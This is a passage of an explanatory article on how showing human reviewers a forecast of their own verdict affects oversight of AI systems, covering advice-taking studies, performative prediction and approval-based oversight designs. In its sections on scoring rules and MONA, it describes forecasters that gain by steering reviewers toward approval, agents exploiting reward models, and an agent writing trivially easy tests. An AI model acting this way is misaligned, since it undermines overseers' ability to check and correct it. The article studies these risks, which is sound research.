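# How showing reviewers a forecast of their own verdict changes human oversight

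## What a forecast of a reviewer's verdict is, and how its influence is measured

A forecast of a reviewer's verdict is a prediction of what that reviewer, or similar reviewers, will decide about a case. Software can learn to make these forecasts from past decisions and show them to the reviewer before they decide. In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person checks what an AI system has produced or proposes to do and can refuse it. The check is valuable because the person might refuse, so showing a forecast changes the oversight if it changes how often people refuse or which cases they refuse.

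Suppose a programmer supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by editing files and running commands. The agent proposes a change to the code that handles customer payments. The programmer must approve or reject it, and the screen shows "you are 92% likely to approve" beside the two buttons. This forecast might make the programmer more likely to approve. The programmer might also resent it and look for a reason to reject, or make the same decision they would have made without it.

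### Forecast, recommendation, prediction about the case

Two other kinds of message could appear in the same place on the screen and look much like a forecast of the reviewer's verdict. One is a recommendation, such as "You should approve this," which states what the reviewer ought to decide. The other is a prediction about the case, such as "This change will break the payment page" or, on a radiologist's monitor, "This scan shows cancer."

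A different fact makes each message correct. The prediction about the case is correct if the page breaks. The recommendation is correct if approval is the better choice, given all the consequences. The forecast of the verdict is correct if the programmer clicks "approve", even if the change turns out to do serious damage. A system could therefore consistently predict that a change will probably break the page, recommend that the programmer reject it, and forecast that the programmer will approve it.

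Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, distinguish some of these quantities in a model of judges who decide whether to detain people before trial. A risk score predicts whether the arrested person will commit a new crime. A guideline converts the score into a recommended decision. The judge's default decision is the one they would reach without seeing the score. A forecast of the verdict would be an estimate of that default decision, which the court's software does not produce. Most research on how people use machine advice has the same gap. Participants saw recommendations or predictions about the case, and whether they would treat a forecast of their own verdict the same way is a separate question.

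### The weight on the forecast

Measuring the response takes three numbers: the forecast, the final verdict and the independent verdict, which is the decision the reviewer would have reached without seeing the forecast. The weight on the forecast is the share of the distance between independent verdict and forecast that the reviewer travels:

weight = (final − independent) / (forecast − independent)

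Suppose a reviewer would independently rate a proposal 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, but sees a forecast of 7. A final rating of 5.5 is half the distance to the forecast, so the weight is 1.5/3, or 0.5. A final rating of 4 gives a weight of 0, and a final rating of 7, which matches the forecast, gives 1. A final rating of 3.4 gives −0.6/3, or −0.2, because the reviewer moved away from the forecast.

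Psychologists have long called this ratio the "weight of advice". Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, credit a version of it to a 1997 paper by Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 such results from 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. All of this advice concerned the quantity itself, so the figures measure how far people ordinarily move towards someone else's answer and don't directly measure the influence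 of a forecast of their own answer.

The weight also depends considerably on how researchers average it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants forecast outcomes for a fictional city, with advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Averaged person by person, the weights were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, respectively. When the researchers instead fitted a single weight to all rounds for each source, which gives more influence to rounds with a large gap between first estimate and advice, they got 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, moving the company's AI from lowest to highest. The intervals around the fitted weights overlap widely, so neither ranking is very reliable.

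An average can also describe nobody. A mean weight of 0.3 suggests people who shift a little each time, but as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out, someone who keeps the first answer on 70% of trials and adopts the machine's answer outright on the other 30% has the same mean. For oversight these are very different people. The second one hands over whole decisions. (In their own experiment, with 89 people judging the mix of colours in a display, averaging was the commonest pattern.)

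Three habits of this literature need care when the displayed number is a forecast of the verdict.

- Researchers commonly round negative weights up to 0 and cut weights above 1 down to 1. Schultze and colleagues did so, noting that such values make up less than 5% of cases. But a negative weight is what defiance looks like. If one reviewer has a weight of 0.2 and another −0.2, the true mean is 0 and the rounded mean is 0.1, which looks like mild deference.
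- The ratio has no value when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking by patients with schizophrenia, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. With a good forecast of the reviewer's own verdict, that rare nuisance becomes the normal case, and the weight exists only where the forecast missed.
- A forecast can matter without moving the verdict. In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, people who received advice very close to their own estimate kept that estimate about 80% of the time, yet grew more confident in it. A programmer already inclined to approve, on reading "92% likely to approve", might likewise approve with more confidence and perhaps less checking. The formula would register nothing.

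### Why agreement alone proves nothing

Many reviews allow only two verdicts, "approve" or "reject". When the forecast differs from the reviewer's own verdict, the reviewer either switches to it or doesn't, so the average weight is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer switches. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance on an AI recommendation the same way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They leave reliance undefined when the two answers match.

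Counting how often reviewers agree with a displayed forecast does not alone show whether it influenced them, because they could also agree with it simply because it is accurate. If a forecast matches 90% of verdicts while hidden from reviewers, those who ignore it will still match it 90% of the time once it is displayed.

When most verdicts go the same way, even a simple forecast can be accurate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run an action. A display that showed "you will approve" on every request would be right 97% of the time, even if it had no influence on users and used no knowledge of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so the same message would be right about plans only 61% of the time.

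The remedy is a hidden-forecast control. The system computes and stores a forecast for every case but displays it on only some of them, chosen at random. Agreement on the hidden cases is the baseline, and only agreement above it counts as movement towards the forecast. Suppose agreement is 90% with the forecast hidden and 94% with it displayed. Agreement could rise by at most 10 points and rose by 4, so the weight is 0.4. In general, the weight is (displayed agreement − hidden agreement) / (1 − hidden agreement).

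That calculation assumes that no reviewer rejects a forecast that would have been right. Suppose instead that reviewers adopt the forecast in 45% of the cases where it would have been wrong and reject it in 5% of the cases where it would have been right. Agreement is then 4.5% plus 85.5%, or 90%, the same as in the control, even though the display has changed the verdict in 9% of all cases. This can be detected only with a record of what the same reviewer thought of the same case before seeing the forecast.

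Researchers can get that record by asking for a verdict before showing anything, as in the weight-of-advice experiments, but asking first changes how people respond. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who formed an estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates were close to it. The programmer who sees "92% likely to approve" before reading any code also gets the advice first, so weights measured by asking for a verdict first may be a poor guide to how the forecast influences that programmer.

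Hiding the forecast on some cases avoids the problem, but the forecasts a reviewer does see may affect how they decide the other cases. Raji and Liu examine a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score on even-numbered cases and none on odd-numbered cases. They worry that the judge, wanting to be consistent, might ignore the score throughout, or might learn patterns from the visible scores and apply them where the score was hidden. In one of their models, a judge responds more to the score as the share of cases showing it rises, so a trial that shows it on half the cases would understate its effect when it is shown on all of them. Economists handle such spillovers by also varying that share between groups. Raji and Liu note that studies of people working with algorithms have rarely done this with each decision-maker as a group.

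### Anchoring, automation bias and reactance

A forecast might shift a reviewer's verdict through anchoring, in which a value seen first pulls a later judgement towards it, even when that value carries no information. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

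The experiment also shows how to estimate a weight when nobody has recorded an independent verdict. The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so the weight is 20/55, or about 0.36. Bailey and colleagues found a similar weight, 0.37, for advice from a neutrally described adviser. The tasks are too different for the match to be meaningful, but the experiment does show that a worthless number can have a weight of ordinary size. The "92" on the programmer's screen could similarly influence a reviewer who has to score the change out of 100, even though it measures the likelihood of approval and not the quality of the change.

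Automation bias, by contrast, means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, takes its definition from work by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's instruction or announcement when they should not have. A programmer who sees "92% likely to approve" and skips the tests could make an omission error without feeling persuaded of anything. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers of high-risk AI systems must enable human overseers to remain aware of this bias. The rules apply to one large class of these systems from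 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Reactance, the urge to act against something felt to limit one's freedom to choose, works in the opposite direction. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of why people resist persuasion, describes it as a motivational state in which people who sense a threat to their freedom want to restore the threatened opinion or behaviour. A forecast of the verdict seems a likely trigger, since it tells people what they will do before they have chosen. But unlike a recommendation, it puts no pressure on them to do it.

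A negative weight does not establish reactance, however. In the studies by Rader and colleagues, people who saw advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to search for additional cues, and their confidence in the advice accounted for their shift away from it. This is closer to scepticism about the advice than to a reaction against lost autonomy. An experiment has to measure more than the final verdict to tell the two apart.

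### Influence and error

A weight above zero shows that the forecast influenced the reviewer, but whether that influence is a mistake depends on what information the forecast adds to the reviewer's own. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that following an AI system's estimate is not in itself a bias, because the estimate may carry information about the question, unlike the wheel-of-fortune spin, which carries none about the United Nations. Whether the label "bias" fits AI advice in general is still disputed. Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as a rational use of a well-meant, independent estimate, because averaging independent estimates usually reduces error. By that standard, the typical weight of about 0.3 is too low.

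*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls it appropriate to accept an AI's answer when the AI is expected to do better than the person. In its example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, but judging each decision by its outcome would wrongly count that occasion as over-reliance.

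Guo and colleagues go further and divide the loss into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from following it on the wrong cases. For example, a reviewer and an AI might disagree on 100 approve-or-reject cases, with the AI correct on 60. A reviewer who adopts the AI's answer on any 60 of these cases has a weight of 0.6. The reviewer gets all 100 right if those are the 60 on which the AI is correct, but only about 52 right if they are picked at random.

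By these standards, a reviewer has less reason to follow a forecast of their own verdict than to follow a good recommendation. A perfect forecast reproduces the reviewer's mistakes, so it is wrong about the case exactly as often as the reviewer is. If it comes from the reviewer's own record, it is not an independent estimate either. Following a forecast can improve accuracy only where it mispredicts the verdict but is right about the case, and building a system to predict approval does not make such errors particularly likely. The forecast's value as evidence also depends on its source. A 92% forecast would be evidence about the code if it came from colleagues who had each read the change. If it came from the programmer's own past approvals, it would be little evidence of whether the change will break the payment page, and if the programmer approves because of it, that approval may feed into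 the next forecast.

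## Theory: how a displayed forecast changes the verdict it predicts

A forecast of people's behaviour can influence what they do if they read it before acting, and so help to make itself true or false. Social scientists worried about this long before software made such forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people may react to them in ways that make them false. Herbert Simon disagreed in a 1954 paper on election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) also disagreed, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, using the example of a commodity's price, which depends partly on the price suppliers expect. Both papers examined whether a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction can publish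 a number that still comes true.

### Forecasts that come true once published

How a displayed forecast changes the verdict depends on a reaction curve, which gives the outcome that would follow each possible forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the curve as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and p is the outcome. A forecast comes true if R(P) = P, which means that P is a fixed point of the curve.

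Suppose a programmer would approve 60% of a batch of similar code changes without seeing a forecast, and seeing one moves the approval rate halfway towards the forecast. A forecast of 80% then produces an approval rate of 70%, and a forecast of 40% produces 50%. The forecast is accurate only if it is 60%, the same as the programmer's approval rate without a forecast.

Simon showed, as did Grunberg and Modigliani, that a correct public forecast must exist if the outcome has upper and lower limits and the curve relating it to the forecast has no jumps. An approval rate lies between 0% and 100%, so the actual rate can't be below a displayed forecast of 0% or above one of 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore pass through a point where the forecast and the actual rate are equal. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

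There may be several fixed points, however. A more suggestible programmer might approve 20% of the batch when the display is 40% or lower and 90% when it is 60% or higher, with the rate rising in a straight line between those displays. Forecasts of 20%, 48% and 90% would all come true. If a developer displayed 90% and then counted 90% approvals, the match would not show that the software understood this programmer well, because a display of 20% would also have come true.

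Finding a fixed point is also harder than proving that one exists. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole reaction curve, including how much people will believe the forecast. In a richer model of markets under uncertainty, Jordan (1980, *On the predictability of economic events*) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

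Palacio-Vera's model contains "trackers", who do what they expect most other people to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do when trying to avoid a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct unpublished one is not, because publishing it creates the expectation that everyone acts on. A message such as "reviewers like you approve 92% of these" might work this way on reviewers who want to agree with their colleagues.

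The theorem's conditions don't hold for a reviewer who always does the opposite of the forecast. If the screen can show only "you will approve" or "you will reject", neither message can come true. Showing a percentage chance of approval doesn't help if the reviewer approves everything when the forecast is below 50% and rejects everything otherwise, because the approval rate jumps from 100% to 0% at 50% and never equals the forecast. If the approval rate is instead 100% minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% would come true.

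*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gets around the jump by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts on either side of it. If the absolute rebel sees 49% on half the cases and 50% on the rest, they approve half of them, close to the average forecast of 49.5%. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn forecasts that match outcomes on average, overall and within chosen groups of cases, however people react to them.

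Such forecasts can still be very poor. In Perdomo's example, the probability of the outcome is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Randomising between 50% and a slightly higher number passes the tests of average accuracy, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast can have in this example. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an expected squared error of 0.01, because the outcome would match it 99% of the time.

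### One equation for the reviewer

The effects on a single reviewer are easier to calculate with the weight on the forecast, defined earlier. Let v be the independent verdict, f the forecast and w the weight:

final = v + w(f − v)

This only rearranges the definition, but using it to predict behaviour assumes that w stays the same from case to case. Unless w is 1, in which case every forecast comes true, a forecast comes true only if f = v, the verdict the reviewer would have reached anyway.

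Subtracting f from both sides gives the error that a developer would measure while displaying the forecast:

final − f = (1 − w)(v − f)

The forecast's real error is v − f, but once the reviewer sees the forecast, the measured error is (1 − w)(v − f). For the earlier reviewer whose score moved from 4 to 5.5 on seeing a forecast of 7, the real error was 3, but the developer measures 1.5, so the forecast seems twice as accurate even though the model is no better. The measured error would be 0 with a weight of 1 and 3.6 with a weight of −0.2.

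This could lead a developer to choose the less accurate of two forecasters. Suppose the first misses by 2 points on average and reviewers give its forecast a weight of 0.2, so its measured miss is 1.6 points. The second misses by 3 points on average, but reviewers give its forecast a weight of 0.6 because its display is more persuasive, so its measured miss is only 1.2 points.

Real weights probably vary. Raji and Liu model judges who respond less to a risk score as it flags more people as high risk, or as they see it make more mistakes. A reviewer might similarly give less weight to a forecast that often mispredicts them. The equation is still useful for seeing which way the errors go, but a developer shouldn't expect to measure w once and rely on it for years.

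### Retraining on verdicts the forecast has influenced

Developers commonly retrain a model on recent data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of what happens when the model has influenced that data. They call a prediction "performative" if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

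If a developer retrains on displayed cases, the next forecast becomes the average final verdict produced by the current one. Its error is therefore

new f − v = w(old f − v)

Each round of retraining multiplies the real error by w. When w is 0.5, an initial error of 3 falls to 1.5 and then to 0.75. When w is 0.9, the same initial error is still about 2.2 after three rounds. When w is 1, the forecast stays wrong by 3 after every round, but every reviewer agrees with it, so the measured error is zero each time.

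When reviewers defy the forecast, the weight is negative and the error changes sign with each retraining. With a weight of −0.2, an error of 3 becomes −0.6 and then 0.12, so retraining corrects the forecast quickly even though the display pushes verdicts away from it. With a weight of −1, the error alternates between 3 and −3 forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a version with outcomes of 0 and 1, in which the outcome is always on the opposite side of one half from the forecast. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, and there is no forecast at which it could settle.

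Their main theorem is that retraining converges on a single stable model if the error measure is well enough behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For squared error and the equation used here, the second condition is that the weight lies between −1 and 1.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a more general equation in which one part of an outcome doesn't depend on the model and the other is proportional to the model's prediction. Setting the coefficients to 1 − w and w gives the equation for the reviewer. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to estimate the model's influence. In the example above, the forecasts are 7, 5.5 and 4.75. The second change is half as large as the first, so w is 0.5, and solving the equation for v gives 4. A developer could in principle recover the independent verdict this way without hiding any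 forecasts.

Hardt shows that the ratio of successive changes isolates the influence only if the reviewer's standards and the weight stay constant between rounds. The method also fails when w is 1, because the forecasts never change and there is no ratio to calculate. Hardt's analysis also allows the influence to differ between kinds of case, so that errors are corrected at a different speed for each kind. If reviewers rely most on the forecast for the cases they find hardest, errors on those cases will last longest.

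### Stable, accurate and right

A model may not be good even if retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model has a smaller error on the data that results from deploying it. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. The distinction matters because a different forecast would have produced different behaviour, which the developer's records don't contain.

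They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of heads by two points. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of about 83% overstates the chance of heads, which is then only about 77%, but it has a slightly smaller expected squared error because it makes the coin more predictable. The gap between the stable forecast and the best one can be much wider than this. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

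Even an optimal forecast in this sense may be of no use in oversight, since accurately predicting a bad approval doesn't make the approval any better. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) models retraining in a way that keeps the correct answer separate from the human one. In its example, a company trains software on doctors' diagnoses, shows the output to doctors and trains the next version on what those doctors decide. Each version is better than the last if doctors improve on the software's suggestions, and worse if the suggestions lead them to do worse than the software alone. Either process can reach a stable point, and a company that measures only agreement with its doctors can't tell which process led there.

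Sühr and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,408 people each solved ten "knapsack" problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Participants saw a model's proposed solution, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast of their own answer. They improved on the proposals at many levels of model quality, although they sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one proposed. Paying for performance made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated from these results that, with repeated retraining, performance would settle at about 92% of the maximum possible value.

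That is fairly encouraging, but participants could add up the value of any solution and compare it with the model's. A programmer reviewing a change to payment code has no such total to check, so there is less reason to expect the reviewer to improve the forecasting software.

### Several reviewers who see the same forecast

Organisations often ask several people to review an important decision, partly so that their mistakes cancel out. A shared forecast weakens this protection. Suppose three reviewers independently score a proposal, and each score differs from the correct one by a random error with a variance (average squared error) of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of the three scores has a variance of 1/3.

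Now show all three the same forecast, which also has an error variance of 1 and is independent of the reviewers. Averaging divides the variance of their own errors by three, but it does nothing to the forecast's error, because all three have absorbed the same one:

panel variance = (1 − w)²/3 + w²

For a weight of 0.7, the variance is 0.09/3 + 0.49, or 0.52. Two reviewers who had seen no forecast would have a variance of 0.5, making them slightly more reliable than the three who had. Adding more reviewers would barely help, because the variance can't fall below 0.49.

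Testing these reviewers one at a time would show that the forecast had helped them, because each reviewer's variance falls from 1 to 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. The damage appears only when someone combines their scores. The panel also looks more convincing, because the gaps between its members' scores shrink to 30% of their former size.

The same forecast would be useful if reviewers gave it less weight. At a weight of 0.25, it counts as a fourth equal opinion and reduces the panel's variance to 0.25. A reviewer working alone should give it a weight of 0.5, but if all three reviewers do so, the panel's variance is 0.33, the same as without the forecast. At weights above 0.5, the panel would do better without the forecast. Each reviewer could therefore be using the forecast sensibly while the organisation gains nothing from showing it.

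### How a model of the reviewer can beat the reviewer

There is also a good argument for showing reviewers a forecast of their own verdict, because reviewers are inconsistent. A tired programmer might reject a change in the afternoon that they would have approved the next morning, and a model of their usual judgement would leave out that variation.

Psychologists studied such models long before modern AI, under the name "judgemental bootstrapping". *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the method as a regression of an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. The regression finds the weight the expert seems to give each piece of information, and the resulting formula applies those weights consistently. Armstrong cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions.

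Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients using scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist's judgements, and the models generally matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. Goldberg argued that clinicians have good and bad days, and that removing this random error makes their judgements more valid.

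Goldberg did not show the psychologists the output of their own models, but the equation for the reviewer suggests how much they could have gained. Suppose the reviewer and the forecast share a persistent error b. The reviewer also has day-to-day noise with variance N, and the forecast has separate noise with variance M. The final verdict then has an error of b plus some remaining noise, whose variance is

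(1 − w)²N + w²M

The weight that minimizes the remaining noise is N/(N + M). If the reviewer's noise has variance N = 1 and the forecast's has variance M = 0.25, the best weight is 0.8 and the remaining variance is 0.2, lower than either alone. Even at 0.37, the average weight that Bailey and colleagues found for a neutrally described adviser, the variance would fall from 1 to 0.43. If the forecast had no noise, the reviewer should adopt it completely. Any negative weight leaves more noise than if the reviewer had seen no forecast.

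No choice of w changes the persistent error b. If a reviewer habitually scores insecure code two points too high, a faithful model of that reviewer does the same, and so does every mixture of the two. A panel has the same problem if its members share the habit. Bootstrapping is therefore most useful for reviewers who are inconsistent but right on average, and least useful for those who consistently miss the same danger.

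The psychologist Robyn Dawes found a further reason to doubt that the benefit comes from modelling the judge. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) reported that even linear formulas with random weights, which were not based on any particular expert's judgments, could outperform human judges as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. Dawes's later article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, discusses an even simpler method, which gives every factor the same weight, and its use in deciding which bullet the Denver police should adopt. If a simple formula about the case does as well as a model of the reviewer, an organisation could display a prediction about the case instead and get the consistency without showing reviewers a forecast of their own verdict.

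These results also come from tasks where the relevant information had already been turned into numbers. A formula can't use information nobody has recorded, such as a programmer's memory that a similar change caused an outage last year. Even in Goldberg's data, the psychologists' departures from a linear formula contained some valid information about the patients. A reviewer who follows the forecast very closely loses such knowledge along with the noise in their own judgment.

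The weight that is best for today's verdict can be bad for the next model. With the optimal weight of 0.8 in the example above, each retraining on displayed cases removes only a fifth of the remaining error, so an initial error of 3 would still be about 1.5 after three rounds. The developer could avoid this by recording the reviewer's own verdict first and then averaging it with the forecast. Averaging also reduces noise, and the developer keeps the independent verdict for training.

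### The forecaster's incentive to steer

So far, the forecaster has influenced the verdict only as a side effect of predicting it. A system that scores better when its forecasts come true can also raise its score by changing what the reviewer does.

Forecasters are usually judged with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which reporting your true belief gives the best expected score. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Suppose a reviewer would have a 70% probability of approving a change without seeing a forecast, and the weight on the displayed forecast is 0.5. Displaying an honest 70% leaves the probability at 70%, with an expected squared error of 0.21. Displaying 100% raises the probability to 85% and lowers the expected error to 0.15, so the exaggerated forecast scores better than the honest one.

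According to a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, a forecaster can score better either by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. A proper scoring rule accounts for only the first. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to make the outcome more certain, which means pushing towards approval in a system where people approve most requests.

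Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster expects to happen once the report is made. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to honest as desired. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, which limits the method's use in code review, where the programmer can often request changes as well as approve or reject. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it for two outcomes.

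This can happen even if the software has no intention to manipulate anyone. If a developer tests several versions on live users and keeps the one that best predicts their verdicts, that version may be the one that influences them most. Ordinary retraining on past verdicts doesn't reward such influence, because those verdicts are already fixed. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) analyses a training method that doesn't reward it either. The method uses a "stop-gradient", which treats the outcome as given when adjusting the model, and this leads to forecasts that are honest about what will happen once the reviewer has seen them.

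A system can be honest in that sense and still steer the reviewer. The suggestible programmer described earlier would fulfil a forecast of 20% or of 90%, so either forecast would be honest. Their expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.09, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of the forecasts it displays would score better by showing 90%, which would also get most of the changes approved. Scoring the system only on cases where the forecast stays hidden would remove that incentive.

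## Oversight proposals that predict human approval

AI agents now act faster than people can check them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action on a long task, and recommends approval at chosen points, review in batches and help from other AI systems. Reviewers also tire, so *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats their attention as a limited resource. Several researchers have proposed asking reviewers to judge only a few actions and having a model predict their verdicts on the rest.

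In most of these designs, a machine acts on the forecast and the reviewer never sees it. The designs are still relevant to cases where the reviewer does see it, because they depend on verdicts that the forecast has not influenced.

| Design | What the forecaster predicts | Who sees the forecast | What it is scored against | How often a person gives a real verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Which of two outputs a person will prefer | The AI system in training | People's recorded choices | For under 1% of the agent's interactions in an early system |
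| Approval-directed agent | The rating an overseer would give an action after long thought | The agent choosing the action | Any ratings the overseer supplies | Rarely, at no set rate |
| Counterfactual oversight | The feedback a person would give if asked | The system making the decision | Feedback on randomly drawn cases | 0.001% of cases in the original example |
| Counterfactual oracle | What will happen if nobody reads the answer | The people who asked, except in scored cases | The outcome in cases where nobody read the answer | In a small random share of cases, if the question is about a verdict |
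| Market making | What a judge will believe after hearing the arguments | An arguing model in training, then users | The judge's final belief | Once per training question |
| Prediction-augmented evaluation | What a trusted evaluator will conclude | Other forecasters and readers | The evaluator's conclusions on a sample | Perhaps 10% of items, though 80% in one small trial |

### Reward models

A reward model learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate an AI system's output. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used one to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The model gave each clip a score, r₁ or r₂, and converted the scores into a forecast of the choice:

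P(person prefers clip 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores give a forecast of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Because people sometimes make mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every forecast below 95%. They fitted the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while the robot or player learned the behaviour with the highest predicted score.

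The people choosing between clips saw only the clips, so the forecast could not sway them directly. The researchers trained several versions of the model and asked people about the clips on which those versions disagreed most, rather than a random sample. This is a sensible way to find comparisons the model can learn from, although it made some tasks harder to learn. But people's answers about these clips don't measure how accurate the model is across all behaviour.

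A second difficulty is that an agent searching for highly scored behaviour tends to find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. A reward model that was accurate earlier in training may therefore be inaccurate for what the agent does now. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting such errors.

### Agents that act on predicted approval

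In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano proposes using predicted approval to choose actions directly. For each possible action, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer rarely has to rate anything, so one person could oversee many agents. The agent's decisions are limited by the overseer's judgement as well as its own. At chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

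The overseer's rating scale affects whether an agent takes a small risk of disaster. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests giving a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses. If that rating were −100, the expected rating for driving would fall to −0.01, and the agent would choose a detour rated 0.9. A forecast such as "92% likely to approve" omits how bad the rating could be, so it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who might have a small quibble from one who might find a disaster.

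Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea at Google DeepMind by training agents on an overseer's approval of each step, without rewarding a step for its later results. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write trivially easy tests under ordinary training but not under MONA, and its MONA-trained version wrote programs that did better on high-quality tests the researchers had held back. The improvement required no extra supervision, because the agent no longer gained from making its next step easier.

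Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* adds a rule that a person reviews a random sample of the cases where the system needs feedback, perhaps 0.001% of them. The review may come long after the decision. Whether or not a case is selected, the system predicts what the person would say on review and acts on that prediction. Christiano keeps the rate above zero because people who never review anything forget how, and because the predictor needs examples.

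In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano adds that the random draw of cases for human review should come after the system has decided. If the system can't predict which cases a person will check, it can't behave well only on those. The person must also give feedback without seeing the prediction of their verdict, because retraining on influenced verdicts would carry that influence into the 99.999% of cases that no one checks.

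A rate of 0.001% would catch few mistakes. A system making a million decisions a day would send ten to a person. If it wrongly predicted approval for one decision in every 1,000, the person would see such a mistake about once every 100 days, and the system would make about 100,000 of them in that time. Such a low rate makes sense only if the predictor is already excellent or individual mistakes do little harm. Christiano expects that weaker systems will need to consult people regularly.

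### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

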